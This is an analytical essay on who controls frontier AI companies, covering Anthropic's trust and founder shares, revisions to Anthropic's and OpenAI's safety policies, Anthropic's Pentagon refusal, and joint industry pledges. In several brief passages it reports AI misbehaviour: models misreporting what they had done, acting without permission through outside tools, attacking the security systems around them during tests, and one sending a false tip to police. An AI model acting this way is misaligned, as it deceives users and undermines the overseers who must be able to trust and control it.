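The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Those four would own less than 6% of the company. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in proportion to the Class A holders' votes. A deadlock would thus leave the decision to the public shareholders, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

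Founders can lose their place in the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The special share disappears if the group has fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. When only three remain, two are a majority and can decide who fills three seats on Anthropic's board. If those two had each given away 80% of their stock, they would still have that power while owning just over half a percent of the company.

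Ya Libnan, which drew on an earlier copy of the prospectus, describes the limit as applying to "co-founders or their successors". If departing founders can pass on their places, the arrangement could continue after all seven have gone.

After the share lapses, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. With seven directors, an outsider who bought most of the stock would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority, even if there were no trust. This protects the mission against a sudden takeover, but it also makes a complacent board harder to replace when shareholders have a good case for doing so.

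### The founders' pledge to give away their shares

The seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. Someone with $4 billion already has little personal use for more, so the pledge weakens the ordinary motive to put profit before caution. The effect may be small for a founder who cares about the charities, because a higher share price would mean more money for malaria treatment or research.

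The founders also keep their control under the pledge. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the special share. In 2016, Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would similarly have let Zuckerberg give away most of his fortune and still run the company. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan the following year. Anthropic's investors have less to complain about because they knew the terms when they bought their shares, but they too bear the consequences of decisions made by people with a shrinking stake in the outcome.

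A charity that receives shares may not get to vote them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two irrevocable agreements filed with the prospectus let Dario Amodei vote the shares held by two charities.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

The trust has five seats, four of them filled in late October. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees hold no Anthropic stock and are paid only for their time, according to *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026). They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

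Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust advises Anthropic's executives on major decisions about AI's risks, and loops found that the company must notify it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees object, their main recourse is through the four directors they appoint, who could outvote the other three and could presumably dismiss Amodei. Zuckerberg or Musk could respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors, but Anthropic's founders have no vote on the trust's four seats.

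For years, outsiders could not check how secure this power was. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus.

The trust's power over the board does not expire, but others can change it. Stokel-Walker writes that any change needs substantial agreement from several parties. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

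On that reading, the founders cannot weaken the trust without their staff, who might refuse because many of them joined Anthropic for its stated concern for safety. But in 2023 an alliance of founders and employees defeated OpenAI's directors, helped by Microsoft's offer to hire the employees. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and Anthropic's staff took his side, the staff would not need such an offer, because they could help the founders overrule the trust itself.

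Employees who join a competitor also lose their special shares, and with them their vote, even if they left in protest.

### Binding themselves or choosing their own overseers

A sympathetic observer can point out that Anthropic's founders did not have to give up the majority of the board. Investors bought shares in SpaceX on much worse terms, and would probably have let Anthropic's founders choose every director. The founders' special share can lapse, while the trust's share has no end date. Founders who wanted only to keep power would more likely have done the reverse. Anthropic is also still a public benefit corporation, and now that it is listed, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue over how its directors balance profit against public benefit.

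A sceptic can reply that the founders helped choose the first trustees, and that earlier trustees chose every later one. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, described the selection to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Founders would have wanted to pick the trustees whether they sincerely wanted strict overseers or pliant ones.

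Other details support the sceptic's case. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to oversee board nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls a majority of the seats. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. The trust can still elect anyone, but its control of the board, which was meant to check the founders, has had the side effect of letting one of them sit on a committee that would otherwise exclude her.

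In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. He may have acted independently until the day he left. But a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who could offer it, and a regulator who moved straight into a senior job at the company it regulated would attract suspicion. A waiting period of a few years would address this problem, which rules against trustees owning stock do not.

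Mowshowitz also regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but none of the present four made a career in AI safety. The current trustees could probably recognise a dishonest executive. They might find it harder to tell whether a worrying test result justified delaying a model, and would have to rely on advisers or Anthropic's own staff to explain it.

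### What the trust has done so far

The trust's visible work is making appointments. In April 2026 it named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. loops lists Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the trust's other choices, though the evidence that it chose Liddell is a process of elimination. Narasimhan and Liddell now make up the board's committee on safety and risk. The trust also added Bernanke in July and Stubbs in October. Neither the trust nor Anthropic has publicly described a case in which the trustees removed a director or made the company change a decision.

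The trustees may still have given good advice in private, as Hassabis may have done at Google, but their handling of a board vacancy is easier to judge. The director Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October. For those five months the board had six members, only three of whom the trust had chosen. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive broke any tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably could not have used that vote to save his own job, but he could have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had disagreed.

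## Safety rules that leaders write for themselves

If Anthropic's directors ever argue about delaying a model, they will probably argue about what the company's safety policy requires. Anthropic's leaders wrote that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached its ninth version by July 2026. OpenAI's leaders also wrote their company's policy. Such policies can restrain employees, who cannot change them. But the leaders can escape them by breaking or rewriting them, and rewriting is usually easier to defend.

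### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The abilities are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human help.

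OpenAI's staff test models during development and before release. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious harm even if it is never released. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so its rules required it to "halt further development" of such a model until it had worked them out.

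Suppose novices complete 15% of the steps towards a weapon with 2021 tools and 40% with a new model. At OpenAI, Altman or his designate makes the final decision on whether that is "meaningful" help, unless the safety committee intervenes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI does not state how certain it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, since two honest executives could read the same results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule.

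A company amends its framework by publishing a new version. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its April 2025 revision. Some of what these frameworks cover now overlaps with legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) describes its own as including practices that go beyond them. The company can change those additional practices without outside approval.

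### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's best-known commitment, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. The sentence contained no exception for competitors' actions.

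Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes it has made since.

| In effect from | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds for help to state weapons programmes and for automating AI research |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
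| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite, with published safety goals and risk reports; the commitment to pause goes |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies that Anthropic is free to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. The 2024 revision shows how a company can loosen a rule for respectable reasons. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility, so it doubled the interval between tests. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and a cynical company would not have disclosed a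 three-day delay, but Anthropic still extended its own deadline after missing it.

The 2026 rewrite went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it the most significant update the policy has had. A few weeks after it took effect, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development" of its systems whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is already free to stop its own work, so the clarification added nothing. Unlike the 2023 version, the new policy did not require Anthropic to pause.

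Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. PC Gamer's headline gave a blunter reason, that pausing was basically pointless with everybody else "blazing ahead". The employee who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic, however, could release itself from its commitments by revising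 the policy.

Critics thought the impression came from more than careless wording. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and argued that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy if it had applied all along. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. He still preferred this to Anthropic silently breaking the promise later.

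Anthropic may well be right that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose much of its ability to study the most capable models. Outsiders could also learn more from the published risk reports than from a pause rule that had never visibly stopped anything. But the same arguments were available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and gained trust from it.

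The rewrite also came at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". So Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause as its models were approaching thresholds that called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI similarly abolished the cap on its investors' returns once the cap might have cost them money. The employee behind Anthropic's rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so the February assessment probably didn't cause it, but the result was the same for anyone who had relied on the promise.

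### OpenAI's exception for a reckless rival

OpenAI wrote an exception into its safety rules ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. Stating this exception is more honest than making an unconditional promise the company expects to abandon. However, competitors also know in advance that their carelessness could loosen OpenAI's rules.

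The condition about overall risk does little to restrain a company once a rival has released an unprotected model. Suppose the rival's model creates a 4% chance of a terrible attack each year, and an equally unprotected OpenAI model would have created the same chance on its own. Most people who would misuse OpenAI's model can already use the rival's, so releasing OpenAI's might raise the total only to 4.2%. OpenAI could sincerely call that no meaningful increase. A third and a fourth company could then make the same calculation and find that each added almost nothing. If the first company later added protections to its model, the danger would hardly fall, because attackers could use the other three.

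Another part of OpenAI's framework became relevant on 7 August 2026, when the company decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had already paused some of its training for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security work had come at "great cost". OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some training of Astra continued under stricter controls.

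OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model, Astra, was Critical, the first it had put at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Some evidence for that judgment came from tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. OpenAI's previous model tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

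So OpenAI did slow down, and it gave something up by doing so. But in less than four weeks it had also decided which safeguards a Critical model needed and that Astra's were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile rewriting the framework, because its models were reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. A halt that the company can end on its own judgment is better than no halt, but it depends heavily on the good faith of the people who make that judgment.

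A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. It would have been hard to predict from their written policies which one would pause.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful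 uses", which would have left the limits to the law and, in practice, largely to the government's interpretation of it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to accept and threatened a blacklisting if he did not. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

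The punishment went beyond the lost contract. President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic put the damage at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company was arguing its case in court and may have overstated the figure, but an order cutting it off from every military contractor must have worried customers with no interest in weapons.

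Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite rulings. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

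On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

No written rule forced Amodei to refuse. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic could have agreed to change that afternoon, as it had already relaxed others. Commercial interest is also a poor explanation. The refusal may have brought Anthropic goodwill from customers and recruits, but few advisers would have recommended provoking the US government shortly before a stock market listing. Staff pressure is harder to rule out, since some employees might have left if Anthropic had given in. Even so, Amodei and his colleagues most likely refused because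 they believed what they had said. Their refusal is the strongest evidence of good faith from any of the five companies, because keeping the promise was so expensive.

Amodei's successor could still accept the Pentagon's terms, and the Americans whom the surveillance clause protects would have no right to object. Even a successor who agreed with Amodei could accept them. According to Reuters, Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, which a better model might change. Its objection that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights should last longer.

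The government, through Hegseth, also attached a very large penalty to keeping the promise, whereas a commitment is usually credible because breaking it carries a penalty. If the appeals court's ruling stands, every AI executive who negotiates with the Pentagon will know that an openly stated restriction can be grounds for a blacklisting.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its September model, in October 2026, but cancelled the launch on 28 September. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain,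 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The Preparedness Framework explains only part of this decision. It set thresholds for three abilities and listed deception separately, among the problems OpenAI was still studying. For deception, it required only that the safeguards on a highly capable model be strong enough to cope with it. OpenAI had newer internal rules by then. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use, and in August the company had announced that it would demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A rule of this kind may have set the bar that Jain mentioned, but OpenAI has not published a level of dishonesty above which it must withhold a model.

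Staff seem to have mattered more here than in Anthropic's case. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns from OpenAI's researchers. They raised these at a good moment, after a month of resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Altman may also have been convinced himself, since he had told employees earlier in September that he wanted to discuss a joint slowdown with competitors, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

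OpenAI also had business reasons to cancel the launch. Few companies want to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work. OpenAI was under investigation in California over the Hugging Face attack, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Siddiqui also reports that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, which made going without a new product less harmful than usual. A leader might have cancelled the launch out of either caution or self-interest.

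OpenAI made a real but limited sacrifice. It lost the use of a finished model for some weeks, but it kept developing others that it expected to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. No published rule would have prevented a different chief executive from launching GPT-6.1, though the Foundation's safety committee could have stepped in.

### Refusing one thing and slowing down

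In one week of February 2026, the same leaders gave up a promise to pause and held to two limits on military use at great expense. They could not have known how holding to those limits would turn out, which weakens the cynical explanation that they kept the promise that made them look brave. They probably treated the promises differently because they were different kinds of promise.

The Pentagon could get AI from other companies, and Google signed a classified contract two months later, so Amodei's refusal may have prevented very little surveillance or autonomous warfare. He still had a reason to refuse, because someone who thinks an act is wrong can decline to take part whether or not others go ahead, just as a doctor can refuse to help with an execution even if a colleague has volunteered. The case for slowing down in a race, however, depends on the harm it prevents, and in the inequality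 for keeping a pledge, that benefit shrinks as a rival's release becomes more likely. A sincere leader who expects rivals to go ahead can therefore abandon a promise to slow down and still refuse to take part in work he thinks is wrong.

A refusal is also easier for outsiders to check, because a contract either permits mass surveillance or doesn't, although vague wording can make even that unclear. Whether a company has slowed down enough depends on tests that it designs and, as Anthropic admitted, on increasingly subjective judgments about the results. A refusal may also do a company less harm than a long pause. Even with billions of dollars of further damage, losing one customer left Anthropic able to compete and to sell shares to the public that autumn, whereas a long pause might have removed it from the leading companies. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 resembles the refusal in this respect,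 because OpenAI gave up one product and kept competing.

A rule about what a leader will refuse to do covers only the actions someone thought to name. The dangers of an AI race mostly build up through ordinary decisions, such as a slightly larger training run or a slightly shorter test, none of which looks like something a decent person would refuse to do.

A company could narrow the gap by turning parts of its promise to slow down into specific things it will refuse to do. For example, it might promise never to start a training run above a stated size until a named outside reviewer had confirmed in writing that certain protections worked. The leaders could still delete the promise, but they could no longer avoid it by reinterpreting it. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, though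 the power to review a risk report is much weaker than the power to stop a training run. A company would also lose much less by keeping such a promise if its competitors made it too.

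## Pledges that companies make together, and how far they are kept

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors, so the leading AI companies have repeatedly and voluntarily made promises as a group. Sixteen accepted White House commitments in 2023 and 2024, twenty joined the commitments launched at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026.

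### How much trust a joint pledge needs

The earlier inequality for keeping a pledge gives a rough idea of what a joint promise adds. As before, the harm is 100, the loss from delay is 30, and the leader cares fully about other people. Without a penalty, this leader delays a dangerous release only if the chance that nobody else will go ahead is more than 30%. A joint pledge can raise that chance, because every leader has told the others that they will wait.

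A joint pledge works only if the leaders believe each other. Suppose six companies sign, and each of a leader's five rivals independently keeps the pledge with probability *q*. The chance that all five keep it is *q*⁵, which exceeds 30% only if *q* is above about 79%. Leaders need less trust in each other if breaking the pledge carries a penalty, and more if a competitor hasn't signed.

| Conditions | Trust a leader needs in each rival |
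|---|---|
| No penalty | 79% |
| Penalty of 15, every breach discovered | 68% |
| Penalty of 15, one breach in three discovered | 76% |
| No penalty, and an outsider with an even chance of releasing | 90% |

A penalty probably helps more than the table suggests, because each leader also expects it to deter the other five. But a penalty does little if breaches usually go unnoticed, so a joint pledge needs monitoring. It also needs clear terms, because an inspector cannot report a breach if nobody agrees on what the companies promised.

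Antitrust law is a further obstacle in the United States. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, so a detailed plan to hold back products could look like a cartel. Companies therefore have some reason to keep joint pledges vague or to make them under government supervision.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight commitments from the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

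1. test their models for dangers, with help from outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do
7. study the risks to society
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

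The July version covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market. Read strictly, it would never have applied to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what all sixteen companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. On the security of model weights, they asked whether a company had described its cybersecurity practices, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question.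 They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. xAI had not signed, so it has no score.

On average, the companies could show that they had done about half of what they promised, but the published versions of the study give different figures. The summary on the journal's website gives 52%, the summary printed with the paper gives 54%, and the results section gives 53.3%. Adobe's score seems to be the cause. The paper lists it as 36.7%, which makes the average of the sixteen scores 52.5%. If Adobe scored 50%, the average would be 53.3%, and the paper's averages for two smaller groups of companies would also be correct.

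Weight security was the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, scored zero. Both summaries give an average of 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. Only five companies scored any points, and the best three of them got two out of three, so the average could not have reached 22.9%.

These percentages measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything, so a company could have protected its model weights well and still scored zero. It may also have stayed silent for a good reason, since describing its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of the three security criteria, so the others could probably have revealed more without harm.

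The scores can also be too generous. Eight companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images largely because they made no models that produced either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, since the White House had never defined what protecting children required.

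Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed a company's behaviour, because the company might have done the same things without it. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies also do this to advertise their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the US government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that this is because the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better.

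### The Seoul deadline

The promise made in Seoul was easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so at least eight of the twenty companies missed it. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August.

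The deadline seems to have had an effect, since several of the twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. Any one of them might have planned to write a framework anyway and chosen that week for publicity, but that is less likely to explain so many at once. Nobody could fine the companies that missed the deadline, so the only penalty was some embarrassment.

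The twelve frameworks scored only 8% to 35% when *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would accept or named the capability level at which they would stop development.

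The signatories had also made a much more demanding promise in Seoul, that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its own policy 21 months later. It could argue that it still honoured the Seoul pledge, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A critic could answer that a company defeats the purpose of the promise if it reserves the right to continue whenever its rivals do. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, and the other signatories did not publicly try.

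### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump signed a two-page accord with six executives at the White House. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others depend on. The White House called the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four steps:

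1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

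Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer checks the one below. It could address a weakness seen at OpenAI, where it is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. If an outside auditor reports directly to the board, the chief executive no longer controls everything the directors hear.

The board committee will probably matter less at some companies than at others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had one, and at Meta and SpaceX the founder can replace the directors who sit on it. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised to.

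Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to examine such complex models, although the accord relies on outside auditors. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

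Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people expected of the companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the AI race would reduce the danger.

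A joint pledge needs monitoring and a penalty for breaking it, but the accord has only the beginnings of monitoring and no penalty. It also barely addresses racing, the danger that most needs a joint pledge. A company can carry out all four steps while training its next model as fast as it can, so a leader may know that a rival has hired an auditor and still have reason to worry that it will release something reckless.

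### What followed the accord

Trump said a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump described its task as coordinating the federal effort to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, which is much broader than checking whether six companies have competent auditors.

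The force soon demanded that AI companies report security incidents and repair any harm, which was not among the four steps. The White House declared this requirement after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the force's warning that "this notification and remediation process is not optional."

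Three weeks after praising self-policing, the administration thus chose not to rely on it in this case. The demand may well work, since companies that saw the government blacklist Anthropic earlier in the year have reason to fear its displeasure. But there is no published penalty for ignoring such a demand, and a later official can drop it as easily as this one made it.

Meanwhile, the companies kept signing pledges. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

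Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. A report on the September accord would be due at the end of March 2027. It would cost the six very rich companies almost nothing, and a company's refusal to publish one would be informative.

### A standards body without a regulator

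Before they went to the White House, three of the six signatories had been planning something more ambitious, a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

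Under the accord, each company arranges its own controls and audits. The planned authority would set common standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify the outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Certification could make audits considerably stricter. An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays it, but it would have a reason to be strict if it could lose the right to audit any company after a careless audit.

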